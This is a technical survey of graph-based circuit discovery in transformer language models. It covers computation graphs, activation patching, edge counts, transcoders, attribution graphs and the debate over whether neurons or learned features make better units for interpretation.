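# Finding and ranking circuits in large neural networks with graph methods, and whether the circuits stay faithful at scale

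## How a neural network is drawn as a graph

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by taking apart its internal computation. Much of this work concerns circuits, which are small parts of the computation that researchers propose produce one behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right name or making a verb agree with its subject. Finding the early circuits in language models took a great deal of manual inspection. Researchers now largely treat the search as a graph problem. They draw the network as nodes and arrows, score the nodes or arrows by how much they matter to the behaviour, and keep the few that matter most. The graph has tens of thousands of arrows for a small model from 2019 and well over a million for a mid-sized model from 2024. How much researchers can learn from the parts they keep depends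 on whether those parts still account for what the whole model does, and on whether that stays true as models grow.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector of several hundred numbers in a small model, or sometimes tens of thousands in a large one. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

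Each layer has an attention block followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. The attention block has several heads that run in parallel and move information between token positions. At each position, a head computes a query vector, and it computes a key vector and a value vector at that position and all earlier ones. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its value gets. The head adds up the weighted values and multiplies the sum by an output matrix. The MLP block acts on each position separately. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix.

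GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block, for a total of 144 heads. It is tiny by today's standards, but circuit researchers have studied it more than any other model, and it is the running example here.

Textbooks usually present an attention block as one unit that stacks the results of all its heads and multiplies the stack by one large output matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that splitting this matrix into one slice per head gives the same output. Each head multiplies its result by its own slice, and the block's output is the sum of these products. The stacked version runs faster on hardware, but splitting the matrix allows each head to be a separate node in the graph.

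### Why every component can read every earlier one

Each block in a transformer adds its output to a running sum, and the next block takes the whole sum as input. Elhage and colleagues call this sum the residual stream. It does no processing itself, and all parts of the model pass information to one another through it.

Follow the stream at one token position. It starts as the embedding, x₀. The first attention block computes some vector a₁ from x₀, and the stream becomes x₀ + a₁. The first MLP block takes that sum, computes m₁, and the stream becomes x₀ + a₁ + m₁. The second attention block takes this longer sum as its input, so it receives the embedding, the first attention output and the first MLP output, all three, as separate terms. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write the general case in one line. If yⱼ is the output of block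 j and fᵢ is the function that block i computes, then

yᵢ = fᵢ(y₀ + y₁ + … + yᵢ₋₁)

where y₀ is the embedding. Every earlier output appears inside the bracket, however many layers back it was written. A term stays in the sum until some later component writes its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that a few heads and neurons do exactly this.

Each component of the network is a node. An arrow (an edge) runs from one component to another when the first component's output is a term in the second's input sum. Some arrows run between neighbouring layers, but most span several, because the input of layer 12 includes the output of a head in layer 1 just as it includes the output of a head in layer 11. The heads in one layer all read the same sum before any of them has added to it, so no arrows join them. That layer's MLP block reads the sum after the heads have added to it, so it gets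 an arrow from each head. No output enters a sum that came before it, so no path along the arrows returns to its start. This makes the graph a directed acyclic graph, which circuit researchers usually call the computation graph.

The model does not process these arrows one by one when it runs. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* that the program keeps only the running total, and that the long-range connections are a way of describing what the total contains. The description is still exact. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) rebuilt eight models from four families as graphs of heads and MLP blocks and compared them with the originals. The summed head outputs matched each attention block to within 6 parts in 10 million, and the final logits matched to within 6 parts in 10,000. Interfering with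 a single arrow, however, requires changing the program, because two readers may then receive different versions of the same term and can no longer share one total. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore had their modified transformer keep a list of all previous outputs and add them up again at each reader, which uses more memory.

The long arrows also define what counts as a direct effect. Suppose head B writes something that both head A and the output read, and A also writes to the output. B then has a direct effect along its own arrow to the output and an indirect effect through A. If arrows joined only neighbouring layers, the direct effect would have no arrow of its own.

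### How strongly an edge can carry a signal

A component writes to the residual stream through its last matrix and reads from it through its first. Between the two, the signal only gets added to other things. So Elhage and colleagues multiply the two matrices together and call the product a virtual weight:

virtual weight of an edge = read matrix of the later component × write matrix of the earlier one

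In GPT-2 small, the stream has 768 dimensions and each head works internally with 64, so the virtual weight from one head to another is a 64 by 64 matrix. It shows how the directions the earlier head writes map onto those the later head reads. If the later head reads none of the directions the earlier one writes, the matrix is zero and the edge carries nothing, although it remains in the graph. This can easily happen because each head works with so few dimensions.

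A head has three read matrices, for its queries, keys and values, so it has three virtual weights for each upstream component. These are worth keeping separate because a signal that enters through the queries or keys changes where the head attends, while one that enters through the values changes what it copies from there. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) write out the three pathways separately in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, and most edge counts treat them as separate edges.

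Virtual weights would give the exact strength of every edge if the stream reached its readers untouched. In most transformers it does not. Before each read, a normalisation step subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their spread, then rescales and shifts the result by learned amounts. Elhage and colleagues show that everything here except the division is a fixed operation, which can be merged into the read matrix. The division is the trouble. If r is what the earlier component computed internally and s is the spread of the entire stream vector at that position, the contribution that arrives is

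(1/s) × virtual weight × r

and s depends on everything that all the other components have written. A large vector from some unrelated head raises s and shrinks the contribution of every edge into that reader. The virtual weight is therefore right up to a scale factor that changes with each input, and comparing paths that pass through different layers becomes awkward, since each layer divides by its own s.

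Tan and colleagues observe that circuit methods put the normalisation inside the reading node, together with the other nonlinear steps (the softmax in a head, the activation function in an MLP block). The graph then stays exact, and only the description of an edge as one fixed matrix becomes approximate. In practice, most methods run the model, change the signal on an edge, and look at the output, so they do not rely on the matrix.

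### A behaviour and a pair of prompts

To find a circuit, researchers need a behaviour they can measure with one number. The most studied example is indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name, "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced the task in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) because a simple procedure solves it, which consists of finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the one that is left.

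Their main measure is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Softmax turns a difference between logits into a ratio of probabilities. Over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small had an average difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences, but its probability averaged only 49% because other words can also follow "to". The logit difference ignores those words and measures only the choice between the two names, which is what the circuit is supposed to explain.

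Each original sentence, called the clean prompt, is then paired with a corrupted prompt, which has the same form but differs in the detail that should change the answer. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) replaces the second "John" with a third name, so that the sentence ends "Sally gave an apple to". "Mary" and "John" now each occur once, so the model assigns them about equal probability and the logit difference falls to roughly zero. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the same kind of corruption to test circuits, though its dataset offers seven others. One of these replaces the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer.

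Comparing a prompt with its twin cannot isolate anything the two share, so the choice of twin limits what a circuit can explain. Here, both prompts are in English, describe people in a store, and call for a name next. A circuit found with this pair therefore explains how the model distinguishes the repeated name from the other one, but not how it predicts that a name comes next. Mueller and colleagues write that the corrupted input largely defines the task. If a random name is swapped in, they point out, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random one, which is not quite the same as producing the right name.

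### Removing a signal

Ablation means replacing a signal inside the network with another value to remove the information it carries. If the behaviour survives, the signal was not needed. Researchers have tried several kinds of replacement value.

Zero ablation replaces a signal with zeros. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from it and suggest this is because zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the signal's usual average as a constant. Mean ablation replaces the signal with its average over a set of reference prompts. This removes information that varies from prompt to prompt, such as which name a head has detected, but keeps information that stays constant, such as the fact that it has detected a name. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, within one sentence template at a time, so that each position kept its grammatical role.

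Interchange ablation replaces a signal with the value it takes on the corrupted prompt. Its advocates argue that zeros and averages can push the network into states that no real input would produce, so that the output breaks for reasons unrelated to the behaviour, whereas a value from a real prompt is one that the component does produce. Conmy and colleagues prefer interchange ablation for this reason, and it has become the usual choice for edges. The case for it is good but not conclusive. Hanna and colleagues think averages would give similar results in practice. On two toy transformers compiled from known programs, Conmy and colleagues' search did badly with corrupted values but recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros. Optimal ablation instead replaces the signal with a constant trained to do the least harm. In Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, circuits found with interchange ablation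 scored better than those found with averages or trained constants, but the scoring also used interchange ablation, so some advantage was to be expected.

Activation patching performs the interchange as an experiment. Researchers run the model on the corrupted prompt and store every component's output. They then run it on the clean prompt, but overwrite one signal with its stored value, and compare the logit difference with that of an undisturbed clean run. If the difference drops from 3.5 to 1, the signal carried much of what the model used to choose "Mary". If it stays at 3.5, either the signal carried nothing relevant or another part of the model substituted for it.

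One can patch a node or an edge, and the two tests differ. Patching a node changes its output for all its readers at once. Patching an edge changes what one reader receives and leaves the others alone. Hanna and colleagues put any combination of patched edges into a single formula. Let z be a component's output in the present run and z′ its stored output from the corrupted prompt, and let k be 1 for an edge that is kept and 0 for one that is removed. Then

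input to a node = the sum, over all its incoming edges, of k × z + (1 − k) × z′

This is the ordinary model on the clean prompt when every k is 1, and on the corrupted prompt when every k is 0. Because z comes from the current run, removing edges further upstream may partly corrupt it.

Wang and colleagues used a closely related method, which they call path patching, in which the changed signal may pass through MLP blocks but not through other heads. They patched the path from each head to the logits at the last word of the sentence. Only a few heads in the late layers mattered. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the layer, then the head, both counted from zero) sharply reduced the logit difference. Patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it, which means that those two heads normally shift the logits away from the right answer.

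### The circuit as a subgraph

From here on, a circuit is a subgraph of the computation graph, meaning a selection of its nodes and edges, proposed as the part that produces a given behaviour. Running the circuit means running the model with everything outside the selection ablated. A separate section on faithfulness covers how closely the result has to match the full model and how to measure the match.

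Wang and colleagues' circuit for the indirect-object task contains 26 attention heads in seven groups, three of which carry out the steps of the simple procedure. Duplicate-token heads respond at the second "John" and signal that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) move this signal to the end of the sentence, where the queries of the name-mover heads read it. The name movers then attend to "Mary" rather than "John" and copy the name they attend to into the output. The S-inhibition heads connect to the name movers through a query edge, and a graph that merged queries, keys and values into one arrow could not show that this connection works by redirecting attention.

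The figure of 26 heads also depends on what the researchers left out of the search. They never ablated the MLP blocks when they tested their circuit. Removing any one of these blocks except the first did little harm, but removing all those after the first left the model unable to do the task. So the 26 heads are a circuit among the heads only, with the MLP blocks left intact. The researchers also selected nodes and kept all the connections between them. Conmy, Hanna and Bhaskar, with their respective colleagues, select edges instead, which is finer because a head can stay in the circuit while most of its connections are removed.

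### Counting the edges

The most common convention has one node for the input embedding, one for each attention head, one for each MLP block and one for the output logits. For GPT-2 small that makes 1 + 144 + 12 + 1 = 158 nodes. Each MLP block and the output node get one edge from every node computed earlier, while each head gets three, one each for its query, key and value inputs.

In the first layer only the embedding has been written, so each of the 36 head inputs (12 heads, three inputs each) has one incoming edge. The MLP block of that layer has 13, from the embedding and the 12 heads. Every layer adds 13 new writers. The number of writers ahead of the heads therefore runs 1, 14, 27 and so on up to 144, which sums to 870 over the 12 layers. For the MLP blocks it runs 13, 26, 39 up to 156, which sums to 1,014. The logits read all 157 writers. The same rule applied to Llama-3.1 8B, a model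 that Meta released in 2024 with 32 layers of 32 heads, gives 1,058 nodes and these edges:

| Edges into | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value inputs | 36 × 870 = 31,320 | 96 × 16,400 = 1,574,400 |
| MLP blocks | 1,014 | 17,424 |
| Output logits | 157 | 1,057 |
| Total | 32,491 | 1,592,881 |

Hanna and colleagues report the first total, and Conmy and colleagues round it to "32,000 edges". For CodeLlama-13B, with 40 layers of 40 heads, the rule gives 3,877,661, which matches the 3.88 million reported by Bhaskar and colleagues. Llama-3.1 saves memory by letting four heads share one set of keys and values, and the table includes each shared input once for every head that uses it. Counting each shared input only once would reduce the total to 805,681. In both columns, inputs to the heads make up more than 95% of all edges, so the total a paper reports depends largely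 on how it counts these inputs.

Papers define the graph's nodes and edges differently. Senthil Kumar gives GPT-2 small 2,041 edges, which is the total (870 + 1,014 + 157) if each layer's whole attention block counts as a single reader. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes a version with only the 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks as nodes. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), Franco, Rohr and colleagues divide the connections more finely. They multiply a head's query and key matrices together and split the product into separate directions. Each edge links an earlier component to the head along one of these directions, so the same two components can have several edges between them.

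The number of edges rises steeply when every token position gets its own copy of each node. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) counts on average between 585,000 and 593,000 edges for GPT-2 small on indirect-object sentences, and about 25.7 million for Llama-3-8B. These are averages because a longer prompt makes a larger graph. According to Tan and colleagues, graphs whose nodes are single neurons can have more than a billion edges even for a fairly small language model.

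All of these totals are correct, but because they differ, the size of a circuit means little unless the reader knows which graph it came from. For example, a circuit with 1% of the edges of GPT-2 small has about 325 edges under the common convention, 20 under Senthil Kumar's, and nearly 6,000 when positions are separate.

Within one convention, the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, because nearly every component connects to every later one. From GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, the number of nodes rises from 158 to 1,058, a factor of 6.7, and the number of edges rises by a factor of 49, a little more than the square of 6.7. For models of this design, the number of edges is roughly one and a half times the square of the number of nodes. Patching every edge once, on a single pair of prompts, takes about 32,000 runs of GPT-2 small and 1.6 million runs of Llama-3.1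 8B, and each Llama run is also slower.

Patching edges one at a time can miss a connection whose loss another one covers. GPT-2 small has 528 million pairs of edges, and Llama-3.1 8B has about 1.3 trillion. Finding the smallest subgraph that performs the task would in principle require comparing all possible subgraphs, and each additional edge doubles their number. The number of possible subgraphs has 9,781 digits for GPT-2 small and about 480,000 digits for Llama-3.1 8B. There can be too many to test even after a search has removed most of the graph. Senthil Kumar calculates that a circuit of 13 edges has 8,192 subsets, which a computer can test one by one, whereas a circuit of 400 edges has 2⁴⁰⁰.

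## Finer graphs: neurons, token positions and learned features

When an MLP block is a single node, a circuit that includes it doesn't show which parts of the block matter. In GPT-2 small, each MLP block has 3,072 neurons. Each neuron uses one row of the block's first matrix to compute a single number, its activation, and adds that number times a fixed vector to the residual stream. The block's output is the sum of its neurons' outputs, so splitting it into neurons is as exact as splitting an attention block into heads. The edges are also simpler, because the virtual weight between two neurons is one number.

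Neuron-level graphs are very large. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons and about 623 million pairs of neurons in different layers. Llama-3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons and about 102 billion such pairs. These are too many to patch one at a time, so work at this level relies on gradients, which estimate many effects in one pass. Removing one neuron also usually changes little because others contribute to the same result, whereas removing a whole head may wreck a behaviour.

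### A node for each token position

In the common graph, a circuit includes an attention head at every token position or leaves it out entirely. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, by Haklay and colleagues, uses a separate copy of each node at every position, so a circuit can include a head at only some positions. Most edges then connect nodes at the same position. To track what attention moves between positions, Haklay and colleagues add edges inside each head that link its output at one position to a key, a value or a query comparison involving an earlier position.

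Scoring edges separately at each token position avoids two errors in ranking them. Most automatic methods score an edge at every position and add up the scores. An edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another therefore gets a total of zero, although it may be the most important edge in the graph at both. Adding the scores also favours edges with small effects at many positions. For example, an edge that scores 1.5 at two positions ranks above one that scores 2 at a single position.

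Haklay and colleagues measured both errors on indirect-object sentences in GPT-2 small. About one in six of the edges in the top 1% depended on how the method combined positions. Preventing the cancellation changed 17.1% of these edges, while ranking by the same rule on different samples of sentences changed only 3.9%. For the other error, the figures were 17.5% and 3.6%.

They also tested the greater-than task, where a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" should be completed with a later year. Circuits that distinguish token positions matched the model about as well as circuits that don't, with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Some of this reduction is automatic, because a circuit that doesn't distinguish positions must include an edge at every position or at none.

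Token positions only line up across prompts if the prompts share a template. For freer text, the researchers use a schema that labels stretches of each prompt by role. For example, "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another are both labelled as the subject. The method adds up the scores within each stretch, then averages them over prompts. A language model can write the schema, with results close to those from human-written schemas. In either case, the writer's choice of labels determines which differences between positions the graph can show.

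### Splitting a connection into channels

An edge can also be cut lengthwise. The directions into which Franco and colleagues split a head's combined query and key matrix are its singular vectors. They come in pairs, u and v, each with a strength σ, that together rebuild the matrix. If x is the stream at the position that attends and x′ the stream at the position it attends to, then

attention score = the sum, over all pairs, of (x · u) × σ × (v · x′)

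Each pair works as a separate channel, and a head in GPT-2 small has at most 64 channels. Since x is a sum of earlier outputs, the score breaks down further into one term for each combination of component and channel. The method estimates how much each term raises the attention weight, then removes the largest terms one by one, recomputing the weight each time, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed terms become edges. The method then repeats this for the heads that wrote those terms, working back towards the input.

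An older version of the method chose components and channels separately and scored them before the softmax. Replacing it shrank the average graph for indirect-object sentences in Gemma-2 2B, a 2024 Google model, from 688 nodes and 7,086 edges to 87 nodes and 215 edges. Most of the remaining signals use one channel. The researchers had a language model describe each signal, then tested whether the description fitted texts that strongly trigger the signal better than it fitted random texts. The descriptions passed for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in the similarly small Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The test is easy to pass, and the largest model had the lowest share of passes.

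The edges in these graphs all end at attention heads. They explain why a head attends to particular positions, but not what happens inside the MLP blocks. Anthropic's attribution graphs, the best-known fine-grained graphs, mostly explain the MLP computation and not the attention patterns.

### Transcoders and the replacement model

Many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. If so, a graph of neurons is exact but hard to read. A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP block, trained to compute the same output using many more units, called features, of which only a few are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature represents one concept.

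Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer version. A feature reads the stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If x is the stream entering the MLP block of layer ℓ, the feature activations there are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(encoder × x)

where JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest alone. The substitute for that block's output is

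ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

where D(k→ℓ) is the decoder matrix that carries features of layer k into layer ℓ. Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ and the real output, added up over the layers, plus a penalty on active features. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token.

Training is the most compute-intensive step. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library, made it feasible for outside groups. Its developers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 65,536 features per layer on Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours, on one machine with eight H100 GPUs.

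The replacement model substitutes the transcoder's outputs for all the MLP outputs. This is a much harder test than reconstructing one layer at a time, because errors compound. During training, the transcoder receives the original model's residual stream at each layer, but in the replacement model it receives a stream that earlier errors have already altered. In the 18-layer model, the average reconstruction error was about 11.5%, yet the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on only 50% of prompts. The researchers chose prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy cases did not inflate this figure.

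More accurate predictions can also come with less accurate layer outputs. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons in each layer of Gemma 3 4B and trained one linear map per layer to correct its output. This matched the original model's next-token predictions more closely than transcoders did, but the individual layer outputs were considerably further off. They conclude that part of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without mattering to the model's behaviour. That is plausible, but they trained the linear maps partly on the predictions themselves, which gave the neurons an advantage.

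### Building an attribution graph for one prompt

Because the replacement model is often wrong, Ameisen and colleagues correct it for one prompt at a time and draw the graph from the corrected version. One of their example prompts is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", a made-up organisation whose acronym the model completes with "DAG".

They first run the original model on the prompt and record how much each head attends to each position and the divisor in each normalisation step. They then hold both fixed. With a fixed attention pattern, a head just moves vectors from one position to another and multiplies them by constant matrices. With a fixed divisor, normalisation divides by a constant. The transcoder has replaced the MLP blocks, so the only nonlinear steps left are the features' thresholds.

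Next they compare the transcoder's output with the real MLP output at every layer and position, and add the difference back as a constant vector. Each correction becomes an error node. The resulting model, called the local replacement model, produces exactly the same output as the original on this prompt. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the error nodes absorb whatever the transcoders fail to capture. Because the corrections guarantee the match, it is not evidence that the features are right.

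The graph has a node for each active feature at each position, each input token, each error, and each likely output token. The edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of s, and w(s→t) adds up all the direct routes from what s writes to what t reads, whether along the stream or through the frozen heads. Routes through another feature do not count, because those are paths made of several edges. The input to t before its threshold is the sum of its incoming edges, including those from tokens and error nodes (and any constant bias). If that input is 5, the graph might divide it into 3 from a feature for the word "Digital", 1.5 from other features and 0.5 from errors.

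Researchers compute the edge weights by working backwards from the output. They take the gradient of one target node's input with respect to the stream at every earlier layer and position, with all the nonlinear steps frozen. They then multiply this gradient by what each earlier node wrote at its layer and position, which gives the weight of the edge from that node to the target. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes how one backward pass finds every edge into one target, so the whole graph takes one pass per target node. The paper limits the graph to the 7,500 most influential features because larger graphs do not fit well in memory.

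Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph by influence, which typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold, and then group similar remaining features by hand. In the acronym example, the graph has separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs through features that promote the word's initial and ends at a feature that promotes "DAG".

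When Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, adds 36 and 59, one set of paths works out the final digit and another the rough size of the answer, a level of detail that a graph of heads and MLP blocks could not show. When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for a final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place but kept the tens digit. They caution against reading too much into this, because reversing the features for a final 9 gave 91, where the same logic predicts 92.

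### What freezing attention hides

The graph shows what information a frozen attention head moves, but not why the head attended to that position. In the acronym graph, "National" has almost no influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word matters mainly by affecting where heads attend, which their graph cannot show.

In other cases the graph omits the whole explanation. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". A well-understood type of attention head does this by attending to the token that followed the previous "Aunt", but the attribution graph shows only an arrow from the earlier "Sally" to the output. The researchers concede that older methods did better here. They also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. According to the graph, the model answered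 B because a feature was active on the tokens after "(B)". The graph does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that happened in the attention patterns, and further experiments only partly explained it.

The graphs also leave out inactive features, even if the output depends on something having switched them off. This matters for refusals to answer, because the researchers found "can't answer" features that are suppressed by knowledge of a famous name. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so tracing a path backward stops when it reaches one. On a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes over the scrambled text were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

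Cross-layer features introduce their own distortion. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from ordinary per-layer transcoders shows a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer graph merges them into features in layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read, but if the original model builds up the signal over several layers, the graph hides that process.

### Replacement score and completeness score

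Two scores measure how much of a graph runs through features and how much comes from error nodes. For both, researchers take the absolute values of the edge weights and scale them so that the weights into each node add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edge weights. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) gives compact definitions of the scores.

- The replacement score is global. It is the share of influence on the output that can be followed all the way back to the input tokens through features, without ending at an error node.
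- The completeness score is local. It takes the share of each node's input that comes from nodes other than errors, and averages these shares, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output.

Suppose a path has three steps, from a token through two features to the output, and each step loses 20% to errors. Completeness is 0.80 because every node gets 80% of its input from non-error nodes. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.51. With five steps, the replacement score would fall to 0.33, while completeness would still be 0.80.

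This seems to explain most of the difference between the two kinds of transcoder. On one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues found similar completeness scores for the cross-layer and per-layer versions (0.80 and 0.78), but very different replacement scores (0.61 and 0.37). On another prompt, the average path was 2.3 steps long in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the per-layer graph. Raising each completeness score to the power of the matching path length gives 0.60 and 0.40, close to the replacement scores. The lengths and scores come from different prompts, so the agreement is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that cross-layer transcoders score better mainly because their paths are shorter.

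On GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, *CLT-Forge* reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95. These scores are hard to compare between studies because a graph with more active features has more routes that avoid errors. Of the four transcoders that *Cross-Layer TopK* tests, the one with the worst reconstruction has the second-best replacement score, which it reaches by using 452 features per token, compared with 360 for the transcoder with the best score. Shabalin and Piotrowski point out that a graph containing every neuron has a replacement score of 1.0. Such a graph has no errors but is too large to read.

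### Do features have to be learned?

Until recently, most researchers thought individual neurons were poor units for interpreting a model. In 2023, raters at Anthropic scored neurons in a small one-layer model for interpretability on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron got 0. Ameisen and colleagues compared two kinds of transcoder with neurons whose weak activations they had set to zero, and both kinds did much better than the neurons on interpretability and reconstruction. *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, from 2026, finds that even the neurons most strongly tied to one concept respond to others. It also finds that different concepts tend to produce activations of different sizes, with little overlap, so the concepts may be easier to separate than they seem.

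The case for going back to neurons started with *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which found that with suitable gradient-based scores, circuits made of MLP neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of features from sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders are related to transcoders, but they reconstruct a model's activations at one point instead of computing a block's output. Using neurons requires no additional training and leaves no error nodes.

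Shabalin and Piotrowski then compared every feature in 13 open transcoders, trained for models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with every neuron in the same layer. In newer models a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, so they treated the two signs as separate units. They called a feature a neuron feature if the directions it reads from and writes to were both similar to those of a single neuron (a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 for both). Neuron features are a minority in each transcoder, but they activate more than ten times as often as the other features. In the late layers of the Gemma models, they account for 58% of all feature activations at 1 billion parameters and 83% at 27 billion. In the last third of the layers, they make up at least 40% of attribution-graph nodes for every transcoder but one, where the share is about 38%.

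The features that didn't copy neurons looked much less reliable. The researchers trained a transcoder with a million features twice, changing only the random starting values. Only 22,000 features had a close match in the other run, and nearly half of those were neuron features. The researchers also compared how the transcoder and the real MLP respond to small changes in input. The whole transcoder and the neuron features alone each scored about 0.3 (1 is perfect agreement), while the remaining features scored about 0.05. A feature that copies a neuron has an advantage on this test because the MLP's response is a sum of its neurons' responses, so the instability between runs is stronger evidence against the remaining features.

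But transcoders found things that neurons missed. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers checked whether the best-matching unit was most active on the phrase itself. It was for 76% of phrases with transcoder features and for almost none with neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it uses three neurons that each have several functions, and the transcoder combines neurons into cleaner features for the colour. Neuron features are also much rarer in early layers. The study covers dense base models and mostly per-layer transcoders, so it does not show whether the cross-layer features in Anthropic's own graphs are neurons too.

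*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay by Cammarata that the interpretability company Goodfire published in October 2026, makes the broader argument that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, when positive and negative activations are treated separately. Roughly another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata acknowledges how much these estimates depend on what counts as one job and on the cutoff for ignoring weak activations.

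The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests the idea in more detail on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model splits each MLP block into many small ones and sends each token to a few of them. Removing the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The researchers also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Given the description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Its token-by-token predictions of the strong activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

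A reply published within weeks, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. The share of neurons needed falls as models grow, from 37.9% to 21.5% across the Gemma 3 family, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Goodfire's figure of 7.8% also left out one expert that is always on. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. For drawing a graph, the number of neurons matters more than the share. A circuit needs only the neurons that affect one output, which are far fewer than 286,000, but a search has to find them among all the active ones.

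Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, suggest that earlier studies were so pessimistic because they looked at what makes a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap looked instead at what it adds to the output. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, though the inputs have little else in common. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They confirm that facts are spread across neurons, since many neurons usually have to be changed to make the model get a fact wrong, but the neurons involved mostly represent related concepts. In *Part 2*, they report that neurons can steer a model about as well as trained methods, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

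On this evidence, a graph of neurons is a serious alternative to a graph of learned features in the later layers, particularly for strong activations. It also avoids the risk of describing a substitute that works differently from the model. Learned features still work better for early layers and very specific concepts. The strongest results for neurons exclude weak activations, where neurons seem to mix concepts most.

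### Reading a graph from the weights alone

An attribution graph describes only one prompt. A single graph, read from the weights, that held for every prompt would be more useful. Transcoder features make this possible in principle, because the virtual weight between two features is fixed, as it is between two neurons. But all the features share one residual stream with far fewer dimensions than there are features, so nearly every pair has some connection. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that superposition is in the residual stream rather than the neurons. If so, choosing better nodes will not solve this problem with the edges.

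Ameisen and colleagues examined a feature that promotes the names of games and found that many of its largest virtual weights led to features with no clear relation to games. They suspected interference, meaning connections between features that are never active together and so have no effect. Weighting each connection by how often its two features are active together made the list much more sensible, but it also raised the rank of some connections with tiny virtual weights. Restricting the analysis to a narrow subject worked better. Among features active on two-digit sums, most connections made sense. For example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both feed features for answers ending in 5.

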